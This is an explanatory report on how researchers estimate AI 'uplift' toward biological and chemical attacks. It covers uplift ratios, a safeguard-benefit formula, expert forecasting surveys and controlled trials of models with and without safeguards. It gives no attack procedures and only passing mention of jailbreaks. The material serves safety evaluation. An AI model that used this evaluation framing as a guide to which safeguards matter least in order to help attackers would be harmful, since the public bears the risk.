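# Expert estimates of AI uplift compared with controlled human trials

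## What an uplift estimate is and why a safeguard model needs one

Companies that build advanced AI systems add safeguards to keep them from helping with misuse, such as training a system to refuse certain requests or filtering questions and answers. Safeguards cost money and sometimes turn away people with legitimate questions, so developers and regulators want to know how much harm a given safeguard prevents. That depends partly on how much the system would have helped an attacker without the safeguard. Researchers call this help uplift, and an uplift estimate quantifies it as the change that access to an AI system causes in a person's chance of success, or in the quality of their work, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have.

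People most often leave out the comparison with other tools. A chatbot that explains a procedure gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation just as fast with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that published attempts to provoke harmful answers from AI systems rarely include such a baseline, so nobody can tell what the system added. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The guidelines prefer the neutral term "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes a gain. AI can also mislead people, so uplift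 can be negative.

### Ratio and difference

There are two common ways to state uplift. The uplift ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The uplift difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. The two can give very different impressions of the same facts, as a scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows. Righetti imagines a future AI system that can coach people through laboratory work, and roughly estimates what share of each of three groups could make a virus with and without its help.

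| Group | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio | Uplift difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points |

The tenfold ratio in the bottom row means that nine more people in every thousand could do the work, while the ratio of 2 in the top row means that 200 more in every thousand could. The number of newly capable people also depends on the size of each group. Righetti counts about 150,000 such PhDs, 20 million graduates and 200 million others, so roughly 30,000, 2 million and 1.8 million of them, respectively, would be newly capable. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, make a similar point about states, which may gain less in relative terms because they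 start from a high level, although even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so researchers can compare a test score with a completion rate. The ratio also stays the same over a chain of steps if AI changes the chance of success at only one of them. Suppose AI doubles the chance of getting through one stage of an attack, from 10% to 20%, and the attacker has a 5% chance of getting through all the others. The chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.5% to 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to half a point. When nobody succeeds without AI, calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a flag for a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable as a warning,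 but a modeller needs a finite number to multiply.

The odds ratio is a third measure, often mistaken for the uplift ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracies, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give an uplift ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

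In their results, which test had the larger gain also depends on the measure. With AI, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on one virology test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. The virology gain is larger as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0) but smaller as a difference (23 points against 31).

### The simplest safeguard model

A safeguard model calculates how much risk a safeguard removes. In the simplest one, people attempt some kind of attack n times a year, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success does harm D, measured in deaths or money. Expected yearly harm is n × p × D. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to compare the danger thresholds that different AI companies have published. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a version,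 labeled a toy model, in which the chance of success depends on how much time the attacker invests.

Let p0 be the chance of success without AI and p1 the chance with an unprotected AI system. Let e be the share of the uplift that the safeguard removes, so that e = 0 is a useless safeguard and e = 1 puts the attacker back where they would have been without AI. With the safeguard in place, the chance of success is p1 − e × (p1 − p0). Subtract yearly harm with the safeguard from yearly harm without it, and what remains is the safeguard's benefit:

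benefit = n × D × e × (p1 − p0)

The last factor is the uplift difference, and the benefit is proportional to it. Suppose there are five attempts a year, each success causes $10 billion in harm, and a safeguard removes 80% of the uplift. If AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the safeguard is worth $800 million a year. A modeller who sets uplift to zero will value any safeguard at nothing, even a perfect one. If the modeller instead assumes an uplift difference of 20 percentage points, a filter that removes only a tenth of the uplift will appear to be worth $1 billion a year. Better testing of the safeguard can't correct either mistake, because such tests only help estimate e, the share of uplift the safeguard removes.

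A modeller who has only a ratio, r, can rewrite the formula as n × D × e × p0 × (r − 1), but this still requires the baseline p0, the success rate without AI. Tripling a baseline of 10% adds a thousand times as much to the success rate as tripling a baseline of 0.01%, so a published ratio is of little use to a safeguard model without the baseline.

The simple formula omits the possibility that AI also leads more people to try, which raises n, or makes each success more damaging, which raises D. Anterola and colleagues give a general form in which n, D and the probability of success all change. Righetti assumes that the share of science graduates who would try in a given year doubles in the AI scenario. If AI raises n or D, a safeguard may have value even where p1 equals p0. The simple formula also requires p0 and p1 for a complete attack, but most measurements cover only part of one.

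### Where the number comes from

Modellers of cyber attacks can check at least some of their inputs against breach reports and records of known software flaws, but modellers of biological attacks have almost no such data. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that none of the three terms is observable. They describe the numbers in such models as "structured expert priors", meaning organised judgements that have not yet been tested against outcome data. Running the real experiment would be unethical, so modellers have to rely instead on informed opinion and trials on safer tasks.

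Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking people for numerical judgements and how uncertain they are about them. The people may be domain experts, such as virologists or biosecurity specialists, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The method's strength is that researchers can ask about a complete attack, a determined terrorist or an AI system that does not exist yet. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues propose, experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success, the time attackers will spend and the chance of success without AI. After looking at tests of what the AI system can do, they also estimate the chance of success with unprotected AI. Every term of the benefit formula except e therefore comes from expert opinion. These estimates can be wrong, and if no attacks occur, there is no record to check them against. In 2026,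 when researchers were able to compare forecasts with the result of a laboratory trial, most of the forecasts were wrong.

A randomized controlled trial measures uplift, but it can cover less than an expert estimate can. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign each to one of two groups, called arms. People in the AI arm may use AI as well as ordinary tools, while people in the control arm get only the ordinary tools, usually the internet. Randomization justifies a claim about cause because it spreads skill, motivation and traits that nobody thought to measure roughly evenly across both arms. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated or skilled might all pick AI, and their skill would look like uplift. As long as the control arm doesn't use AI and the arms differ in nothing else, any gap in results comes from AI access or luck, and researchers can use statistics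 to estimate how large a gap luck could plausibly produce.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks. The uplift ratio was 0.79 and the uplift difference was minus 1.4 percentage points.

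With nine successes in all, those figures could easily have been different by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. A safeguard model needs the difference between the two success rates, not their ratio. For the same counts, Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives an interval for the difference of about minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points.

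A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, provided the statistical model and prior assumptions behind it are sound. Most readers wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. To calculate a credible interval, the analyst updates the prior assumptions with the data. Hong and colleagues used this method after the trial to pool all five of their tasks, and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence, since the earlier interval is for finishing a sequence of three tasks and this one is for a single task.

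Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish, but far fewer people did. Using the control arm's actual success rate, they recalculated their power to detect a doubling of the odds as about 36%. Such a trial would miss a real doubling nearly two times in three, so "no significant difference" is a poor reason to enter zero uplift in a safeguard model.

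Researchers disagree about how to guard against this. Vaccaro and colleagues regard a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. They want at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter to safety, and they want anyone who claims there is no meaningful uplift to test that claim directly. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper instead warns that false positives will set bad precedents in a young field, and asks for much stronger statistical evidence than usual before anyone announces a new effect. With a fixed number of participants, that stricter standard means more missed effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) emphasizes a rich record of how participants use the AI and where in the procedure they succeed, which could help someone design a better safeguard. To estimate a safeguard's value, the modeller still needs a figure for p1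 − p0, and an estimate with its interval is more useful than a verdict of significant or not significant.

Even a large, well-controlled trial measures the effect of one AI system on particular people doing a particular task over a particular period. The participants in the 2025 trial were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. The organisers provided a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. The AI models were those available that summer, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and from laboratory work, so a modeller cannot simply substitute a figure from another type of study. Estimating p1 − p0 for an attacker with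 a current system from any of these results therefore requires expert judgement.

The earlier example assumed five attempts a year, $10 billion in harm per success and an 80% safeguard. With those inputs fixed, the safeguard's value depends on the uplift estimate. If finishing the laboratory sequence were the whole of an attack, the success rates that the trial's planners assumed would imply an uplift difference of 21.6 points and make the safeguard worth about $8.6 billion a year. The trial's central estimate would make it worth nothing, and the top of the interval would make it worth about $2.8 billion a year. Someone building the model has to pick an anchor, the estimate of p1 − p0 that the calculation starts from, and then decide how far the other evidence should move it.

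## How to read an expert estimate of biological uplift

Experts who estimate how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon may be answering any of four questions: what share of people will succeed in each arm of a trial, how much AI raises the chance of getting through some stage of an attack, when an AI system will pass a certain test, or how likely a catastrophe becomes in a given year once one has passed it. The answers are not interchangeable, and researchers can check only some of them against an outcome.

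### Which answers researchers can score

Forecasts of a trial's results are the easiest expert estimates to score. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what percentage of each arm would finish the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. The organisers later measured both percentages, and most respondents had expected AI to help the novices more than it did.

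Risk modellers more often ask for the uplift itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for doing so one parameter at a time, such as the chance of getting through a single stage of an attack. A panel of experts estimates each parameter at several levels of AI capability. Each expert first writes down a best guess and a confidence interval alone. The panel then discusses the figures, the experts may revise theirs, and the organisers combine the results. This procedure, known as IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is meant to reduce overconfidence. Modellers can skip parameters that AI could hardly change, such as the chance of getting through a stage that nearly everyone already passes.

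Discussion may make a panel's estimates more careful, but it doesn't verify them. A trial can check the share of novices who can keep a cell culture alive, but not the chance that a terrorist group releases a virus without being caught. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn models of this kind into numerical danger thresholds. They produced an illustrative threshold for cyber attacks but judged the available evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any number.

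A forecast of when an AI system will reach a given score is easy to check by running the test. An estimate of the yearly risk of a catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of a decade without an epidemic is 97% under the first estimate and 86% under the second. If the risk is constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. An epidemic next year would favour the higher figure by only 5 to 1. A forecast of how AI changes the risk is harder still to score, since nobody can observe the same year with and without the AI system.

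### The survey of July 2025

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the study as the largest yet of expert views on AI and bioweapons. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. The panel isn't a random sample of biologists, and people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may be more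 worried about the subject than others in the profession.

Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, an AI system tested in the first quarter of 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. In others, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

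The researchers also asked how far safeguards would bring the risk back down. AI companies would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models private (weights are the learned numbers needed to run or modify a model) and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

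| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Multiple of the unconditional risk | Increase over the unconditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 1 | none |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 | 0.95 points |
| Same influenza scenario, with the safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.1 points |

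The Forecasting Research Institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, and it is tempting to read that as the risk without AI. But it is the respondents' forecast for 2028 with no condition attached, so it already allows for the possibility that AI passes the test. For any one consistent forecaster with these answers,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × x

where q is the forecaster's probability that AI passes on time and x is the risk if it doesn't. If q is 10%, x is about 0.17%, and passing the test multiplies the risk by nine instead of five. If q were above 20%, x would have to be negative, so anyone who gave both answers must have thought an early pass unlikely. Group medians need not obey the formula exactly.

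The 1.2-point increase reflects whatever else respondents think comes with a high score, as well as the test result itself. A respondent who expects AI to pass in the 2030s, but is asked to imagine a pass in early 2026, will probably imagine faster progress in everything else too.

The two largest figures in the table are the median expert's estimates of risk if AI could answer questions about experiments as well as a team of virologists (1.5%) and if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus (1.25%). The influenza scenario seems a much bigger step, because it would remove one of the main obstacles to an attack. The gap between the two figures could be noise in a sample of 46, but it is harder to explain why the influenza figure isn't far higher. Respondents may have treated both scenarios as signs of the same general level of AI, or they may have had a rough sense of "much riskier"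 and written down about 1% for it. Either way, the survey is better evidence that experts expect risk to rise than of how much each capability adds.

In the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 extra points, or about 89%. A developer can't use that figure as e, the share of uplift that a safeguard removes, for its own filter, because it covers a whole package of safeguards. The package includes a law about DNA orders that would stop some attackers whatever their chatbot told them. Williams and colleagues found that the package also brought the risk close to 0.3% when AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

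The medians don't show how much the respondents disagreed. Nor do the 95% confidence intervals on the institute's chart, which get narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. A later survey by Parry and colleagues gives a better idea of the spread. It asked 77 respondents for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those two probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

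Superforecasters gave results similar to the experts' in the July 2025 survey. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, however, superforecasters generally gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than specialists did, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the tournament's forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, while domain experts put it at 1.22% and 8%. That event is hundreds of times deadlier than the one in the 2025 survey, and the question had no condition about AI, so the agreement in 2025 may not mean the gap has closed. Still, anyone quoting "the experts" on biological risk should check which group the number came from.

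### The forecast that came due

Respondents also predicted when AI would reach each level of capability, and most chose dates between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. TIME reported that respondents didn't know SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, was already testing AI systems on the same questions. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

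It matters whether an AI is compared with a team of experts or with individuals. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts does on the test, because a comparison with virologists working alone gives less context. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) used the more common comparison with expert virologists and found that o3 scored twice as high as they did on the questions without images. It also found that the best AI score on those questions more than quadrupled across models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

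Forecasters expected AI to pass the test later than it did, while another panel expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Each error comes from only one result, but together they are a good reason not to apply a single correction to everything experts say about AI. A modeller who concludes from the missed date that experts underrate AI, and so raises the experts' uplift estimates, will move those estimates further from the trial result.

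One possible explanation is that a test score and a novice's success depend on different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports a newer AI model's score on the same virology test, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A novice in the laboratory also has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and do the work by hand.

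After o3's result, TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times as likely as a year earlier. That follows only if the experts stand by their conditional forecasts now that the condition has been met. Parry and colleagues asked their question in August 2025 or later, months after the result was public, and their median was 0.3%, not the 1.5% in the conditional forecasts. They defined the event slightly more broadly, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. But their panel was different, with a larger share of superforecasters, and some respondents may have counted on new safeguards. The institute planned to question the original experts again, which would be a fairer test. Until then, modellers shouldn't use 1.5% as a current expert estimate, because it is what experts in early 2025 expected to believe.

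### The sceptical review of 2024

Two months before the survey closed, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) took a much calmer view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argued that the published science did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons, and that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. For chatbots, they relied on four early studies of whether AI can help people plan an attack. Researchers in one study, with a few groups of students, reported that it could, but they did not compare AI with the internet. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but published too little detail to judge its significance.

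This part of the review is outdated because the models are now several generations old. Small studies without a significant result are also weak evidence that uplift is zero. Peppin and colleagues overstate their own table when they write in its caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, since they list the significance of Anthropic's study as unclear.

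Peppin and colleagues' argument about the whole chain of an attack holds up better. An attacker needs an intention and an idea, then a pathogen's genetic data, a live pathogen made from that data, a way to grow and test it, and a way to release it. Better information helps mostly with the early stages. The later ones also require equipment, materials and hands-on skill, and the review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later stages. The 2025 laboratory trial has since tested some of that link. Its result fits their argument better than it fits the forecasts, although nine successes in total are too few to be conclusive.

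By the same argument, the July 2025 survey has a weakness. To estimate total risk, respondents have to work through the whole chain in their heads, and readers see only the final number. Two experts may both answer 1.5% for incompatible reasons, while a difference between answers may come from a single stage that a trial could check. Asking about each stage separately, as in the IDEA procedure, at least shows where experts disagree.

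Later expert statements are more worried, but few call the uplift substantial without qualification. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. It also calls the real-world impact unclear, partly because key evidence is secret and some tests are prohibited. The same year, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats (quoted in Righetti). In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, where they found the evidence mixed.

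These statements are compatible with much of what the sceptics wrote. Nobody seriously disputes that AI's scores on biology tests rose sharply after 2024, but people still disagree about what holds most attackers back. The scores are alarming if the main obstacle is knowledge, but if it is laboratory skill or access to materials, a model could answer every question on the virology test correctly and still change the success rate very little.

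### What to check before using the number

The first thing to check is which population the estimate describes. "Non-expert" can mean almost anyone or only people with scientific training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing whether AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, uses the term for people with at least minimal technical education in a relevant science. In Righetti's scenario, science graduates are ten times as likely as the general public to be able to make a virus without AI, so the definition alone can change the baseline tenfold. The size of the event varies even more. The framework covers attacks with 100 or more casualties, while the July 2025 survey covered events with more than 100,000 deaths.

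Questions put to experts often don't specify the AI system. Williams and colleagues defined the system by a test score, which let respondents consider one that didn't exist yet. But o3 reached that score in April 2025, and the survey has no separate estimate for a system well beyond that level. A modeller who needs a figure for a late-2026 system has to extrapolate, and should record the extrapolation as their own judgement.

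An expert asked about risk may not have thought to compare AI with a search engine. The July 2025 survey compares forecasts under different assumptions about AI, so part of the rise in forecast risk could come from changes unrelated to the difference between having a chatbot and having only the internet.

A forecast for 2028 reflects the laboratory equipment, laws and AI systems that respondents expect in 2028, so a modeller can't use it in a calculation for this year without adjusting it. Forecasts that run to 2030 or 2050 are cumulative, so the modeller has to convert them to yearly rates before using them.

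An expert estimate also depends on which safeguards the respondents assumed. If they assumed that AI companies would keep refusing dangerous requests, their estimate already reflects some of the benefit of safeguards, and a modeller who treats it as the risk from an unprotected system will underestimate that benefit. The influenza scenario's comparison of risk with and without safeguards is more useful here than the 1.5% figure, because respondents had to consider the safeguards explicitly.

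Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence if they share people or data. Righetti's model puts the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI raises graduates' success by ten points and also helps plan attacks. The model's support for the survey is not fully independent, because Righetti co-wrote the survey, used data from a forecasting survey to build the model, and had help from the Forecasting Research Institute with the forecasters who reviewed it.

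Finally, a modeller has to know whether the number is a ratio, a difference or a total risk. The survey's fivefold rise is a ratio of yearly risks, not of one attacker's chances of success. Its difference of 1.2 percentage points already reflects how many people try, so in the benefit formula it replaces n × (p1 − p0), not just p1 − p0. Multiplying it by an assumed five attempts a year would make the safeguard look five times as valuable as it should. Dividing 1.2 points by five attempts gives about 0.24 points per attempt, provided that AI doesn't change the number of attempts and that every epidemic in the forecast is deliberate. The second condition may well be false. Parry and colleagues, for instance, counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, and a filter that stops terrorists from getting help does little to prevent those.

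## How to read a trial that scores written plans and answers

Most published uplift trials are written-task trials, in which people draft a plan, write a laboratory protocol or answer questions, some with AI and some without. Their work is then scored by experts or against an answer key. Because nobody carries out the work, researchers can cover stages of an attack that would be too dangerous to test. But a safeguard model requires the probability that an attack succeeds, and these trials produce only scores. Someone has to judge what a score would mean in practice, and in many of the trials the score itself already depends on experts' judgement.

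### Trials in which experts judge whole plans

In January 2024, RAND published one of the first trials with a control arm, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen three-person teams played groups planning a biological attack. The main comparison covers 12 teams with a similar mix of skills. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

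Four biologists scored the plans' science and four security specialists scored their operation, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), so a plan that was hopeless in one respect scored low overall. One cell with AI scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been almost 2.9.

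The cells with AI averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points has a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The individual scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. No plan from either group was a sound basis for an attack.

The members' skills seemed to matter more than AI access. Two additional cells, whose members knew little about biology or AI, used the chatbots and scored 2.12 and 1.25. A cell of people skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 cells, but judging from its chat logs and interviews, the score seemed to come mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature.

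Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights used the same basic method with far more people. Their July 2026 study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned for six hours with only the internet, and another planned for six hours with a pre-release AI model. A third group planned with the internet, then revised their plans with the model in a second session of four hours.

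This design yields two measures. "Generative" uplift compares plans that people wrote with AI from the start with plans they wrote without it. "Revisionist" uplift compares each plan in the third group before and after revision. Some of the revisionist uplift may come from the four extra hours, because nobody spent that time revising a plan without AI.

At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI, after facilitators removed telltale remarks about the model. The experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chances of success as percentages. The researchers called uplift "material" if at least one measure showed a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of its scale in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Only the radiological plans met this test. The biological plans,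 49 written with AI from the start and 90 without, showed the least sign of uplift.

"No material uplift" doesn't mean zero uplift. On a percentage scale, a gain of nine points would fail the test even if it were certain. With the five attempts a year, $10 billion in harm and 80% effective safeguard assumed earlier, an uplift difference of nine points would make the safeguard worth $3.6 billion a year. Requiring a result to pass twice also reduces statistical power. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, the chance of detecting it in both would be 64%.

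The same study shows that good advice doesn't always produce uplift. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as expert-level, yet the chemical plans did not show material uplift. People with only the internet may have found advice that was nearly as useful.

### Trials in which experts apply a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each part earns, which leaves scorers less room for personal judgement. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five tasks covering the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release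 of a pathogen, and typically finished in about three hours.

Biosecurity specialists wrote the rubrics, and the graders didn't know who had used AI. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. This correction is standard because each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. But OpenAI notes in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, the result would have been significant.

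Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, advised readers to treat both trials as lessons for designing better studies rather than as conclusive findings.

Anthropic has since run a series of trials on its Claude models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the early design. Eight to ten people in each arm had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One arm had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The Amazon study's survey of earlier trials lists Anthropic's 2025 results as ratios of average scores, with 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.

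Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a later trial with a stricter rubric. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known virus. Graders awarded up to 96 points and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

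The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet. Ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. In a separate trial, ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and 11 others were the control group. This difference is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is less helpful than Opus 4.5, because the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with groups of ten the gap could easily be chance.

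Anthropic reports a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The trial found "significant uplift", but one unusually weak chemist could considerably lower the average of a three-person control arm. In a biology exercise, five teams planned attacks with the model and rated its help as moderate to high at most stages. Those ratings are the users' own opinions, and all five plans had critical gaps.

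### A trial with an answer key

When a test has an answer key, graders don't have to judge how promising an answer looks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The odds ratio for a correct answer with AI compared to without it was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If novices without AI get 5% of answers right, that interval means novices with AI would get between 12% and 27% right, an uplift of 7 to 22 percentage points.

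Only part of the study was a conventional randomized trial. For the coding and design tasks, the researchers randomly assigned each of 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds to one arm. Ten other people took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternating helps cancel out differences in ability, but the results on those tests come from a few people answering many questions.

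AI improved the average score on seven of the eight tests. The exception was a virology design task in which all participants received the key scientific paper. The average score on that task was 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed much of the help AI could have given, which was finding the right source. If so, uplift on such tasks depends heavily on how hard the information is to find without AI.

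The best AI model working alone scored higher than novices working with AI on most of the tests with data for both. The novices sometimes failed to get the best answer from the models or to recognise it. A more skilled user might therefore gain more than the trial suggests. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

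Experts have to write an answer key too, but other people can check it against published research before anyone takes the test. A key can't measure how well people would carry out a plan, and in the 2025 laboratory trial AI made much less difference than it did here.

In all the trials below, the control arm had the internet but no AI.

| Trial | Participants | AI system | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
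| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 cells of three in the main comparison | Two 2023 chatbots, safeguards on | Expert panel, 9-point scale | 0.22 points lower with AI, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024, experts | 50 | GPT-4, refusals removed | Blinded experts with rubric, 10-point scale | Accuracy up 0.88 points, not significant after correction |
| OpenAI, 2024, students | 50 | GPT-4, safeguards on | Same | Accuracy up 0.25 points, not significant |
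| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per arm | Claude Opus 4, safeguards off | Deloitte with rubric | Average score 2.53 times as high |
| Anthropic, earlier protocol trial | 10 with AI, 11 without | Claude Opus 4.5 | Rubric with 18 critical failures | 5.6 critical failures with AI |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 12 with AI, 6 without | Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards off | Same | 4.3 critical failures with AI, significantly better than control |
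| Anthropic, 2026 | 7 with AI, 3 without | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards off | External experts | "Significant uplift" in chemistry |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Several 2025 models, safeguards on | Known answers | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17%; odds ratio 4.16 |
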